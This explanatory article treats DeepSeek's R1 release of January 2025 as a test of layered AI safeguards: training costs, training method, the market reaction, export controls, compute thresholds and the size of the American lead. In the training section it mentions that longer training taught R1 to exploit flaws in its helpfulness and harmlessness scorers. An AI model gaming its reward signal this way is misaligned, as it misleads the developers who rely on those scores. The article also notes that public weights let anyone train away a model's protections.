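# The January 2025 DeepSeek shock as a test of layered AI safeguards

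## What DeepSeek released and which safeguards it tested

The DeepSeek shock was an abrupt change in beliefs about artificial intelligence (AI) in late January 2025. On 20 January, DeepSeek, a Chinese company from Hangzhou that was little known outside the field, released a language model named R1. It came close to the best American models in mathematics and programming at a small fraction of their price, and anyone could download it. A week later, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American App Store, and the chip designer Nvidia lost more market value in one day than any company had before.

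Investors wanted to know whether the world would still need so many chips. People who work on AI safety were worried because several of the protections they relied on were based on the assumption that powerful AI would be very expensive to build and would stay on the servers of a few American companies, and R1 looked like a counterexample.

### From V3 to R1

DeepSeek was obscure but well funded. It is a subsidiary of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades by algorithm. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder and chief executive, had earlier co-founded the fund. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a Financial Times report that by mid-2022 High-Flyer had acquired more than 10,000 of Nvidia's most advanced AI chips at the time. Only four other companies in China, all large technology firms, owned as many.

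DeepSeek released its general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V3, over Christmas 2024. Willison's blog post *DeepSeek_V3.pdf* (2024) noted that the model's weights had appeared on 25 December without any documentation and that the paper followed a day later. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training. V3 has 671 billion of them and uses 37 billion to process each token, which is a word or a piece of one (DeepSeek, 2024). In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company reported results comparable to those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then leading models from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic. It put the cost of the final training run at $5.576 million, the figure that alarmed investors a month later, at the end of January.

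R1 is a reasoning model, a language model trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek built it on V3, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the method. The researchers started with the version of V3 that had only learned to predict text. They gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a computer can check, with no written solutions to copy. The model made 16 attempts at each problem, and a fixed rule scored each attempt on whether the final answer was correct and the working was in the required format. Training then made attempts with above-average scores more likely. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's answers grew longer, and it began to check earlier lines and start again. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

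That experimental version was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese within one answer. For R1, DeepSeek added readable examples and general tasks to the training. R1 scored 79.8% on the same competition.

DeepSeek (2025) announced R1 on 20 January, described it as "on par with OpenAI-o1", OpenAI's reasoning model, and priced it at $2.19 per million output tokens. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, the economist Taboga (2026) compares this with the $60 that OpenAI charged for o1-preview, about 27 times as much, and judges the two models broadly equal on mathematical and scientific reasoning. CSIS argues that the gains in price and performance continued trends many years old, and that the surprise was that they came from a Chinese laboratory.

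DeepSeek also published R1's weights, making it an open-weight model. The licence lets anyone copy, alter and sell the model and use its outputs to train others. A closed model such as o1 runs on the company's computers, so the company can watch for misuse and cut customers off. Customers can run an open-weight model on their own machines, and the developer has no way of getting it back. Such a model may be less open than the term suggests, since, as Taboga points out, the developer can keep the training data and the rest of the development process private. DeepSeek released six smaller models alongside R1, which it had trained on R1's outputs, a technique known as distillation. They need far less hardware, and by DeepSeek's own account the two largest matched OpenAI's o1-mini.

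Much of the confusion that followed came from mixing up training and use. Training is the one-off process that produces the weights; V3's training used 2,048 Nvidia chips for a little under two months. Use, which engineers call inference, happens every time someone asks the finished model a question. Each answer costs little, but the total cost grows with the number of users, and a reasoning model adds to it because it may produce thousands of tokens of working before a two-line answer. In a statement that appears in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*, Nvidia stressed in its own defence that inference needs large numbers of its chips too.

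Both activities run on AI chips, processors that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations side by side. Nvidia designs the leading ones, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them using machines from the Dutch firm ASML. Because chips are physical objects from a handful of firms, they are a convenient point at which to regulate AI. A government can block shipments, and a legislature can use the amount of calculation in a training run as a rough sign of the resulting model's capability. Both tools look weaker if a good model suddenly needs far less calculation. DeepSeek says it trained V3 on H800s, a chip with reduced performance that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market to stay within the American export rules of October 2022.

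### 20 to 28 January 2025

DeepSeek released R1 on the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. That same day, Trump signed *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), an order that does not mention DeepSeek but revoked 78 Biden administration actions, including Biden's 2023 order on safe and trustworthy AI.

On 21 January, his first full day in office, Trump presented the Stargate Project beside the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle (Fortune, 2025). The partners promised to invest $500 billion in American AI infrastructure over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately, and to "secure American leadership in AI" (OpenAI, *Announcing The Stargate Project*, 2025). Construction had already begun in Texas.

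These dates matter for tracing effects back to R1. A 78-item order signed on the day of the release was surely in preparation before it, and so was a building programme of Stargate's size. But both came in the period that observers later searched for DeepSeek's influence, and both pushed towards fewer rules, more building and more talk of American leadership, which people also expected from DeepSeek.

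Markets then barely moved for several days. Taboga dates the main reaction to 24 to 27 January, after figures on the app's popularity and outside analyses of the model had begun to circulate. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) also places the peak of public attention on 27 January, a week after the release, but it bases that date on app rankings, share prices and press coverage rather than on the Bluesky posts it studies.

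By that Monday DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT in the American App Store. It also led the free-app rankings in 51 other countries, according to Mok's Stanford University essay *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*. The company restricted new sign-ups and blamed "large-scale malicious attacks", the news agency AFP reported in Fortune's *DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies* (2025).

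Nvidia's shares closed down 17%, a loss of $589 billion in market value. The previous record for a single-day loss was about $279 billion, also set by Nvidia, in September 2024, The Edge Singapore reported. Nukta, a news site, puts the January loss at $593 billion, and CSIS puts it at more than $600 billion.

Investors sold shares in companies that supply AI computing, from chips to electricity. *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap* (McKenna, 2025) reported that by mid-afternoon the chipmaker Broadcom had lost over 19% and Oracle, one of Stargate's funders, roughly 15%. The power companies Constellation Energy and Vistra were down 20% and more than a quarter, respectively. Their shares had soared in 2024 because investors expected data centres to need their electricity. Most other American shares rose that day. The Milwaukee Independent reported that the S&P 500 index fell 1.5%, largely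 because a few technology giants make up so much of it, while the Dow Jones average gained 0.7%. Meta, a large buyer of AI chips, ended 1.9% higher, according to Taboga.

On Tuesday 28 January Nvidia rose 8.9% and the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite 2.0%, according to the Inquirer's *Nvidia, US stocks close higher after Chinese AI shock*. Nvidia's shares were still about 10% below their level before the 17% fall.

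Taboga declines to estimate how much of the fall R1 caused. Companies were reporting their earnings at the time, and the percentages describe price changes over those days without isolating any one cause. AFP's report also mentions other news, including Trump's threat of tariffs on Colombia that weekend and the interest-rate decisions due later in the week. But the tariff threat does not explain why a power company would lose a quarter of its value on a day when most shares rose. The pattern of losses across companies is better evidence of R1's role than the totals are. It fits the reasoning that if good models are cheap to train, the world will need fewer chips, and so fewer data centres and less electricity to run them.

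DeepSeek published R1's weights, price and technical paper on 20 January, and had published V3's training cost in December. The technology did not change over the following weekend, but by Monday 27 January more people had heard of it and had settled on an interpretation.

### Six layers of protection

Safety engineers usually combine several protections, or safeguard layers, so that the failure of one does not lead to disaster. This approach is called defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the example of nuclear power, where operators aim for high reliability in normal operation but also maintain surveillance systems and emergency plans in case of failure.

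Suppose a house has a burglar alarm, a floodlight over the back door and a camera. A burglar who gets past one of them still has to deal with the others. But if all three run off the same fuse, they all stop working when it blows. The blown fuse is a common cause, meaning a single event or false assumption that weakens several layers at the same time. Layers with a common cause tend towards correlated failure, which means that they fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Multiplying their individual risks of failure then underestimates the risk that they all fail together.

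*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) describes a case in which an aircraft carrying a bomb with four safety mechanisms broke up. The break-up disabled two of the mechanisms and the fall disengaged a third, leaving only one.

The protections around AI are less tidy than this. Nobody designed them as a set. Some are laws, some are company practices, and at least one is simply a favourable state of the world. Six of them bear on R1:

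- The American lead is the time by which the best US models are ahead of the best Chinese ones. Its value for safety was that American developers could spend some of that time on testing and caution without losing first place.
- Export controls are the US rules restricting the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Their job was to slow Chinese developers down by keeping the best hardware from them.
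- Compute thresholds are quantities of training compute above which a law imposes extra duties on a model's developer. Regulators count this compute in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and the aim was to catch the most capable models while leaving small developers alone.
- Resistance to a race consists of the arguments, norms and diplomatic contacts that keep governments and companies from cutting corners for fear that a rival will get there first.
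- Safety work in governments and companies means looking for dangerous abilities and faults in models, and acting on what turns up.
- Control over model access is the power of a developer that keeps the weights on its own servers to monitor users, block them, and repair or withdraw a faulty model.

An American lead protects people only if the leader uses it to improve safety, so it only loosely counts as a safeguard. It belongs on the list because other layers depend on it. Export controls exist partly to preserve the lead, and a comfortable lead makes the race somewhat less urgent, which makes it easier for companies to hold a model back for another month of tests. Computing power also links layers, since export controls and compute thresholds both treat it as a proxy for capability.

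A cheap, capable Chinese model with public weights therefore affects all six layers, at least in theory. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges one of these connections, warning that anyone who has a public model can train it further and so weaken its built-in protections. Each layer has to be examined separately to see whether R1 made it fail or whether people only feared so for a few weeks.

### Belief, policy and function

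Four questions apply to every layer: what assumptions about the world it depended on, what R1 showed about those assumptions, how beliefs and policies changed afterwards, and whether the layer then became less effective.

The answers often do not move together. R1 could expose a false assumption without changing opinion, the official rules or the strength of the protection. In the house with the burglar alarm, a flat battery removes the protection without affecting the owner's confidence. A newspaper story about clever burglars can keep the owner awake even though the alarm still works. The owner may also cancel the alarm contract to save money in the same week the story appears, and a neighbour could easily mistake that for a response to the story.

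The DeepSeek episode includes an example of each of these. On 27 January investors lowered their expectations of future demand for AI chips, but Taboga records that demand did not decline over the next eighteen months. The repeal of Biden's AI order was a real policy change that came within hours of R1's release, but R1 did not cause it. Some protections had also weakened before anyone outside noticed. CSIS attributes much of DeepSeek's success to flaws in the first export controls, which the US government had partly corrected in October 2023, fifteen months before R1. On that account, the public learned of an old failure in January 2025. A government that assumes R1 caused the weaknesses it exposed may fix the wrong thing.

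What people believe can also affect whether a safeguard works, more so for some safeguards than others. An export rule stops a shipment whatever investors think of it, as long as officials keep enforcing it. But if enough people in two governments become convinced that they are in a race, they will start to race, and resistance to a race will be lost without any change in the technology.

The evidence is also uneven. Share prices and public statements are noisy evidence of what people believed, and laws and orders are dated, but it is harder to measure how well a layer of safeguards worked. Showing that a layer worked less well after January 2025 requires some measure of what it did before and a reasonable guess at what would have happened to it without R1, since a new president was already changing policy that month.

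## How much R1 cost and why the figure misled

The figure that alarmed investors in January 2025 came from a single multiplication, and it was about V3, the general-purpose model underneath R1. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, each trillion took 180,000 GPU-hours, a GPU-hour being one hour's work by one AI chip, so this main stage came to 2.664 million. Extending the length of text that the model could handle added 119,000 GPU-hours, and the final tuning 5,000. DeepSeek assumed that an H800 chip rents for $2 an hour:

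2,788,000 GPU-hours × $2 = $5,576,000

R1's own training came on top of that. DeepSeek published its cost only in the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*, which appeared in the journal Nature in September 2025. The training took 147,000 GPU-hours, which cost $294,000 at the same rental rate. That included $202,000 for R1-Zero, the experimental version that learned purely by trial and error, $10,000 for preparing examples and $82,000 for R1 itself. V3 and R1 together therefore cost about $5.87 million, roughly twenty times what someone would have assumed from reading only the headline of CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explained that the $294,000 was in addition to the earlier $6 million or so.

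Many people suspected that DeepSeek had made up the V3 figure. *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*, by the research group Epoch AI, checked whether it was plausible. The size of the model and the amount of text determine how much arithmetic the training needs, and the chips' specifications determine how fast 2,048 of them could do it. If the run took the reported 55 days, the chips worked at about 23% of their theoretical maximum, which is unimpressive. Epoch AI concluded that the figure was, if anything, high for a model of this design. The check relies on DeepSeek's own report of the amount of text.

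### What the $5.576 million leaves out

DeepSeek never claimed that this sum covered the full cost of developing V3. Its report excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation experiment removes one component to see whether it mattered. The investor Gavin Baker cited that exclusion when he called the $6 million figure misleading, Fortune (2025) reported on the day of the crash.

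Those experiments were probably expensive. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* estimates that they used two to four times as much computing as the final run, which would add $11 million to $22 million at $2 an hour. The estimate draws on some experience, as the writer's own team had tuned about 1,000 models to settle the recipe for one, Tülu 3. V3 also learned some of its reasoning from an earlier model in the R1 series, and the figure leaves out that model's cost too.

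The figure also excludes salaries, for a report with 139 technical authors, and the cost of the chips outside the final run. A rent of $2 an hour covers part of a chip's purchase price, but only for the hours of that run, and a laboratory that wants to experiment needs its chips all year. Interconnects puts DeepSeek's annual costs closer to $500 million.

In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis gave even higher figures. They estimated that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion and that operating them cost $944 million. They believed the company had access to around 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the family that includes the H800. These are the firm's own estimates, and they cover more than language models because DeepSeek shares the chips with its parent fund, which uses them for trading. It would be wrong to treat the $1.6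 billion as the cost of R1 or the $5.576 million as the cost of DeepSeek.

Much of the confusion in January came from comparing DeepSeek's smallest cost figure with its rivals' largest. In *Written Testimony* to the science committee of the US House of Representatives, Allen objected to this comparison between $5 million for one successful run and the hundreds of millions that American firms supposedly need. The $5.576 million figure is best read as roughly what a competent team would pay to rent the chips and repeat the run if it already had DeepSeek's design, data and code.

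### Where the savings came from

Even the cost of repeating V3's training run was strikingly low. Willison compared V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open-weight model at the time, which took 30.84 million GPU-hours to train on a similar amount of text, 11 times as many as V3.

The main reason is an architecture called a mixture of experts. An ordinary model uses every parameter to process every token, so Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters each time. Most of V3's layers contain one shared block that processes every token and 256 alternative blocks called experts. For each token, a small routing component scores the experts and selects the eight with the highest scores. V3 therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, or 5.5%, on each token, about an eleventh as many as Llama.

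In this design, the router may send nearly everything to the same few experts, which wastes the others. To prevent this, DeepSeek gave each expert a bonus in the scoring, and after every training step it cut the bonus of overloaded experts and raised that of idle ones. The experts also sit on different chips, so data has to travel between them constantly. By Epoch AI's rough calculation, this traffic alone could have taken longer than the whole 55-day run if DeepSeek had handled it naively. DeepSeek's engineers ran the transfers while the chips were calculating and limited each token to four of the cluster's eight-chip machines.

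DeepSeek also did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the more usual 16-bit ones. An 8-bit number takes up half the memory, and the chips can in theory multiply 8-bit numbers twice as fast. But eight bits allow only 256 different values. If a group of numbers shares one scale, a single very large number stretches the scale and the small ones lose precision. DeepSeek therefore scaled the numbers in small groups, and it kept the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of a 16-bit run's. Training in 8 bits was less novel than it looked, since Patel and colleagues report that leading American laboratories had done it for some time.

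A third technique, compressed attention memory, mainly makes the finished model cheaper to run. As a language model writes, it stores a record of every earlier token so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for each new one. The record grows with the conversation and fills up the chip's memory. V3 stores a much shorter code for each token and reconstructs the details when needed. Patel and colleagues put the reduction in the record's size at about 93.3%. This matters a great deal for a reasoning model, which writes thousands of tokens before it answers. DeepSeek had introduced the technique in its V2 model in May 2024, eight months before the January 2025 shock.

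### Training R1 on answers a computer can check

R1's own training stage was cheap partly because V3 was already good enough to solve some of the problems. Trial and error works by reinforcing successful attempts, so it can't improve a model that never succeeds.

The training problems in *DeepSeek-R1* included 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 from programming competitions, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. A mathematical answer scored 1 if it matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise. A program had to pass a set of hidden tests. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically.

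The algorithm rated each of the model's 16 attempts at a problem against the other 15:

advantage = (score − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training reinforces attempts with larger advantages more strongly. If 15 of the 16 are right, each right attempt gets only +0.26, so a rare success on a hard problem has much more effect than another success on an easy one. If all 16 score the same, the model learns nothing from that problem. An older standard method trains a second model, usually of similar size, to estimate how well an attempt is going. Comparing the attempts with one another saves the computing power that the second model would need.

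DeepSeek did not reward the intermediate steps, but words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent in the model's reasoning during training.

The later stages that turned R1-Zero into R1 added only about two percentage points on the AIME competition, but they raised the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, where another model judges the answers to general requests, from 24.7 to 87.6. These stages used a few thousand readable examples, more trial and error, about 800,000 selected answers and a last round that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. The method is much weaker where nobody can write a rule for checking the answer. Other models had to score helpfulness and harmlessness, and DeepSeek used these scores only in the final 400 steps because longer training tended to teach R1 to exploit the scorers' flaws.

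Before DeepSeek disclosed the cost of this stage, Epoch AI estimated it at about $1 million, guessing that the model made 64 attempts at each problem. Patel and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek was withholding the figure to hide how many chips it owned. DeepSeek later disclosed that it had used 512 chips for less than two weeks. This does not support their suspicion, though the disclosure also leaves out preparatory experiments.

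### Why the recipe mattered as much as the price

DeepSeek said in its release note that it was fully disclosing R1's training techniques (English text in Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version*). It kept its training data private, but the method was what other laboratories lacked. OpenAI had shown in September 2024 that this kind of training worked, but it had not explained how, and users could not see o1's reasoning.

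Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that almost all the reinforcement-learning work on language models in 2025 might have taken some inspiration from R1. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the Nature paper on R1, said other laboratories' attempts to replicate the work suggested that DeepSeek's training method was good enough without copying OpenAI's outputs, which OpenAI reportedly suspected DeepSeek of doing. Epoch AI observed that a limited amount of training on worked examples was also enough to turn a base model into a competent reasoner, which may be why OpenAI hid o1's reasoning steps.

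DeepSeek could have raised its prices or closed its service the next day, but it could not take back a published method. The papers also brought the $5.576 million figure slightly closer to what anyone else would have to spend on a similar model, because their readers could skip some of the experiments that the figure excludes. Interconnects argues that if a laboratory released a model like V3 with its full data and code, the quoted cost would be true at face value.

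### R1 against o1

DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's own reports, since the model was hard to reach from mainland China. All the numbers are percentages.

| Test | Subject | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics problems | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 49.2 | 48.9 |
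| Aider-Polyglot | Code editing | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| MMLU | General academic knowledge | 90.8 | 91.8 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 30.1 | 47.0 |

Epoch AI counted o1 ahead of R1 on 6 of the 11 measures for which DeepSeek reports both scores. Patel and colleagues' accusation that DeepSeek left out tests on which R1 does not lead is therefore wrong as stated. But companies choose which tests to publish, so Epoch AI expected o1 to be slightly better overall. The two models are closest in mathematics, where checkable rewards work best, and furthest apart on factual recall.

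The gap in price was far larger. OpenAI's *o1* page lists the full model at $60 per million output tokens, the same as o1-preview and about 27 times R1's price. Input was also about 27 times as expensive, at $15 per million tokens against DeepSeek's $0.55. An answer with 10,000 tokens of reasoning would cost about 2 cents from R1 and 60 cents from o1.

Epoch AI attributes most of the 27-fold price difference to OpenAI's profit margin, and Patel and colleagues think that DeepSeek was selling at cost to win customers. The price difference therefore doesn't show that R1 was 27 times as efficient. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a reasoning model released a month before R1, caused no panic, although Patel and colleagues say it was cheaper and beat R1 on the three benchmarks that Google reported.

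### On the trend or ahead of it

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's costs were about what anyone following the field should have expected. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls by a factor of about four each year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet for "a few $10M's" 9 to 12 months before he wrote in late January 2025, so by then an equally good model should have cost a third to a quarter as much. He counted V3's somewhat lower quality as another factor of two, so on trend V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as Sonnet.

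Eight times $5.576 million is about $45 million. If Sonnet cost less than that, V3 cost more than the trend predicted, as Amodei suggests.

Much of this rests on his judgement, and he competed with DeepSeek and was arguing for stricter export controls. The factor of four is a guess, though Patel and colleagues cite the same figure. In 2020 his team published an estimate of only 1.68 a year, which excluded gains in hardware and engineering efficiency. At that rate, V3 would have beaten the trend if Sonnet cost more than $19 million.

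The choice of comparison matters even more. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, five months before V3. At a fourfold annual decline, costs would fall by a little less than half in five months, but V3 got better results than Llama with an eleventh of the GPU-hours. V3 was therefore a large advance over the best model that outsiders could inspect, even though its cost was unremarkable compared with Anthropic's private costs. The difference could be explained if the leading American companies had quietly become much more efficient than Meta, and Epoch AI did judge DeepSeek to be about six months behind them in software efficiency.

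The advance was still real. Amodei calls V3's engineering impressive, and he thought it was geopolitically significant that a Chinese company was the first to demonstrate the expected fall in costs. Zhou, Kourabi and Patel (2025) argue in *DeepSeek Debrief* that the fuss over R1's price overshadowed the bigger achievement of matching the reasoning behaviour of OpenAI's models.

Amodei describes early 2025 as a "crossover point" when several companies with a strong base model could catch up cheaply. Reasoning training was so new that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains. He expected this period to end as the leaders raised their spending on reasoning training to hundreds of millions of dollars and more.

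He also rejected the inference behind the fall in Nvidia's shares. If a new method cuts the cost of reaching a given quality from $10 million to $5 million, a company will usually still spend $10 million to get a better model. Patel and colleagues reported within days of the crash that DeepSeek's models were already increasing demand for Nvidia's chips and affecting their rental prices.

### Which layers the news affected

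The low cost of V3's final training run was real, and it mattered for the two layers that rely on computing power. If 2,048 reduced-performance chips could produce a near-frontier model in under two months, export controls limited any single training run less than many people had assumed, and a compute threshold based on older, less efficient models could miss newer ones. R1's scores were also real, and they narrowed the American lead, at least in mathematics and programming. Publishing the weights and recipe weakened control over model access. It also complicated safety work, because testers who had concentrated on a handful of laboratories would have more developers to watch.

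People misread the figure to mean that a small outsider had matched America's best models for $6 million in total. This belief strengthened talk of an AI race, since a rival that can catch up for so little money seems to leave no time for caution. It also made export controls look pointless, even though DeepSeek had probably needed tens of thousands of chips to get that far.

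## The American lead over China

The American lead helps safety only if it is longer than the delay that safety work causes. Suppose an American company discovers late in development that its new model is dangerously good at planning cyberattacks, and that a fix will take five months. If the best Chinese model is twelve months behind, the company can pause for the fix and still be seven months ahead, but if the gap is only three months, the same pause would leave the company two months behind.

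A long lead could also let a country set terms for everyone else. In his essay on DeepSeek, Amodei wrote that if China could not get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have the most powerful models in 2026 or 2027, at least for a time. Because AI systems can help build better ones, he thought these countries might make that temporary lead last. But nobody can use the same months for both purposes, because a country that wants a permanent lead has to develop AI as fast as it can, whereas the company with the faulty model was supposed to stop.

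### Four premises

The plan of slowing down while ahead depends on four premises:

1. The lead exists.
2. The leader knows roughly how long it is.
3. It lasts even while the leader slows down.
4. The leader would spend it on safety.

R1 did not disprove the claim of an American lead. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks on one scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Every model at the top of the index between 2023 and December 2025 was American.

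R1 cast more doubt on the claim that the leader knows how long its lead is. Within days of the release, AI strategists were cutting their estimates of the lead by a year or more. If they had been that wrong in December, they could be wrong again. A president needs to be fairly sure that the lead is longer than six months before approving a six-month pause.

Whether the American lead would last through a pause depends on how Chinese laboratories make progress. If they mainly copy what American laboratories have shown to work, they will slow down when the Americans do. If they can advance on their own, a six-month pause shortens the lead by six months. R1 is consistent with both possibilities, because DeepSeek followed OpenAI into reasoning models but had to work out its own training method. *The Game Board has been Flipped*, an essay on AI strategy posted on 28 January 2025, raises this question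 and doubts that anyone will know the answer well enough to convince decision-makers that slowing down wouldn't make the United States lose the race to China. It also assumes that China will be able to steal American model weights. Such a theft could end the lead in a day, even if China's own laboratories were far behind.

R1 gave no evidence about whether the leader would give up some of its lead for safety, since that depends on decisions in Washington and California. The premise that it would may be the weakest of the four. Epoch AI found that from September 2024 the top score on its index rose in a straight line, at 14 points a year. A long joint pause by the leading companies would have left a flat stretch in that line. R1 did not make people more willing to give up the lead, either. CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* advised the US government to invest more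 in AI infrastructure and incentives, and Amodei wanted stricter export controls, both as ways to lengthen the lead.

### What people believed before and after

*The Game Board has been Flipped* gives the clearest figures for how beliefs about the American lead changed. It reports that the United States was commonly thought to be about two years ahead of China. Its new estimate was 3 to 12 months, though it notes that American companies tend to keep their best models private.

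CSIS describes the earlier view more loosely, as a belief in a decisive American advantage that came partly from huge computing budgets. It concludes that the gap was narrower than people had assumed. *AI Strategy Updates that You Should Make*, another essay from late January, puts V3 level with the best models of about May 2024, seven months before its release. It recommends seriously questioning any plan in which the United States keeps its lead throughout. Amodei estimated that V3 came close to American models 7 to 10 months older.

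This is weak evidence of what people thought before R1. Both descriptions of the old consensus were written after it collapsed, and people who have just been surprised may exaggerate how sure everyone used to be. The two-year figure is one writer's recollection of what others believed. A poll from December 2024, repeated in February with the same people, would be much stronger evidence.

On Epoch AI's index, the American lead was widest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier. Someone who followed published scores could therefore have known that, by this measure, an estimate of two years was too high even then and far too high by the end of 2024.

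### Whether R1 shortened the lead

Most of the later measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones. This is a reasonable proxy for comparing China with the United States, because nearly all the leading Chinese models have open weights and the best American ones do not.

*How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, dates each open-weight model by the earliest closed model with the same score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. V3 matched Claude 3 Opus, putting it 9.8 months behind, the widest gap in the record. R1 came out 25 days after V3's technical report. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts R1's lag at 130 days on another of the firm's indices, exactly the time between the release of OpenAI's first reasoning models on 12 September 2024 and R1's release. Epoch AI's scores are consistent with this, with R1 at 139, between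 OpenAI's o1-mini of September (137) and o1 of December (143).

R1 shortened the American lead in public models from roughly 7 to 10 months at Christmas 2024 to a little over four months in late January. But most of the fall in people's estimates, the part from two years to under ten months, was a late correction, because V3 had been public for weeks and GPT-4 had lost its lead over Chinese models the previous spring.

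R1 shortened part of the American lead because DeepSeek moved fast. Interconnects says the Chinese laboratory switched to reasoning models extremely quickly and released one sooner than many American companies. That kind of advantage disappears when the others make the same switch. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, and by late December no Chinese model had passed it on Epoch AI's index. The lead was then more than eight months, about what it had been before R1. Amodei had expected the period of cheap catching-up to end, and on this evidence he was right about 2025.

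These figures are less exact than they look, because Epoch AI's uncertainty range for R1's score runs from 136.9 to 141.2. At 14 points a year, those 4.3 points amount to nearly four months of progress, which is almost as long as the lead.

R1 therefore does not seem to have weakened the lead as a safeguard. The lead recovered within the year, and there is little sign that anyone had been about to use it to slow down. Strategists had discussed slowing down while ahead, but it was not written policy, so the government had no rule to repeal. The idea did become harder to defend after January 2025, because anyone who proposed a long pause had to explain why China would not use it to overtake the United States.

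### Why the estimates disagree

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026. It was 2.2 months behind the best closed models in yaroslavvb's record, the smallest gap up to that June. DeepSeek's own test results also implied a lag of about two months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model too and estimated a lag of about eight months (CAISI, 2026).

CAISI used nine benchmarks from five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Its method comes from school exams. It treats models as students and tasks as questions, and it estimates every student's ability and every question's difficulty together. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

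p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI converts ability to a scale on which 200 extra points triple the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 800. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. DeepSeek's own figures, however, show V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6.

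The choice of tests accounts for most of this disagreement. On a well-known set of competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 97% and Opus 4.6 scored 92%. V4 Pro did worse than Opus 4.6 on two tests that CAISI had reason to think were absent from anyone's training data. It solved 46% of a set of abstract puzzles, against 63% for Opus 4.6 and 79% for GPT-5.5, and scored 44% at rewriting software in another programming language, against 60% and 78%.

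A developer can tune a model to popular benchmarks, or the benchmarks' answers can accidentally end up in its training text. Either would make the American lead look shorter than it is. But V4 Pro also did badly on a hard cybersecurity test that CAISI does not count among its held-out tests, so leaked answers are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

CAISI's estimate of an eight-month American lead deserves more weight than DeepSeek's figure of two months. CAISI is part of the US government, and its result favors American companies, but it chose its benchmarks before it saw the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly.

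The same split appeared three months later with Kimi K3, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) put K3 about 1.5 months behind the US frontier on Artificial Analysis's main index and about five months behind on a provisional version of Epoch AI's. More than half of the first index consists of office-style tasks for AI agents and short programming problems, and scaling01 treats it as a measure of everyday usefulness. Epoch AI's index gives more credit for hard tests that separate strong models from one another.

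Both lags can be correct, and which one matters for safety depends on the danger. For cyberattacks, the American lead over Kimi K3 was clearer than the model's general scores suggested. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British and American testing bodies, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

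Differences in real-world use are even harder to convert into a lead measured in months. Amodei said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained much better than V3 at real-world programming, and *AI Strategy Updates that You Should Make* also ranks V3 somewhat below Sonnet in practice, despite their similar benchmark scores.

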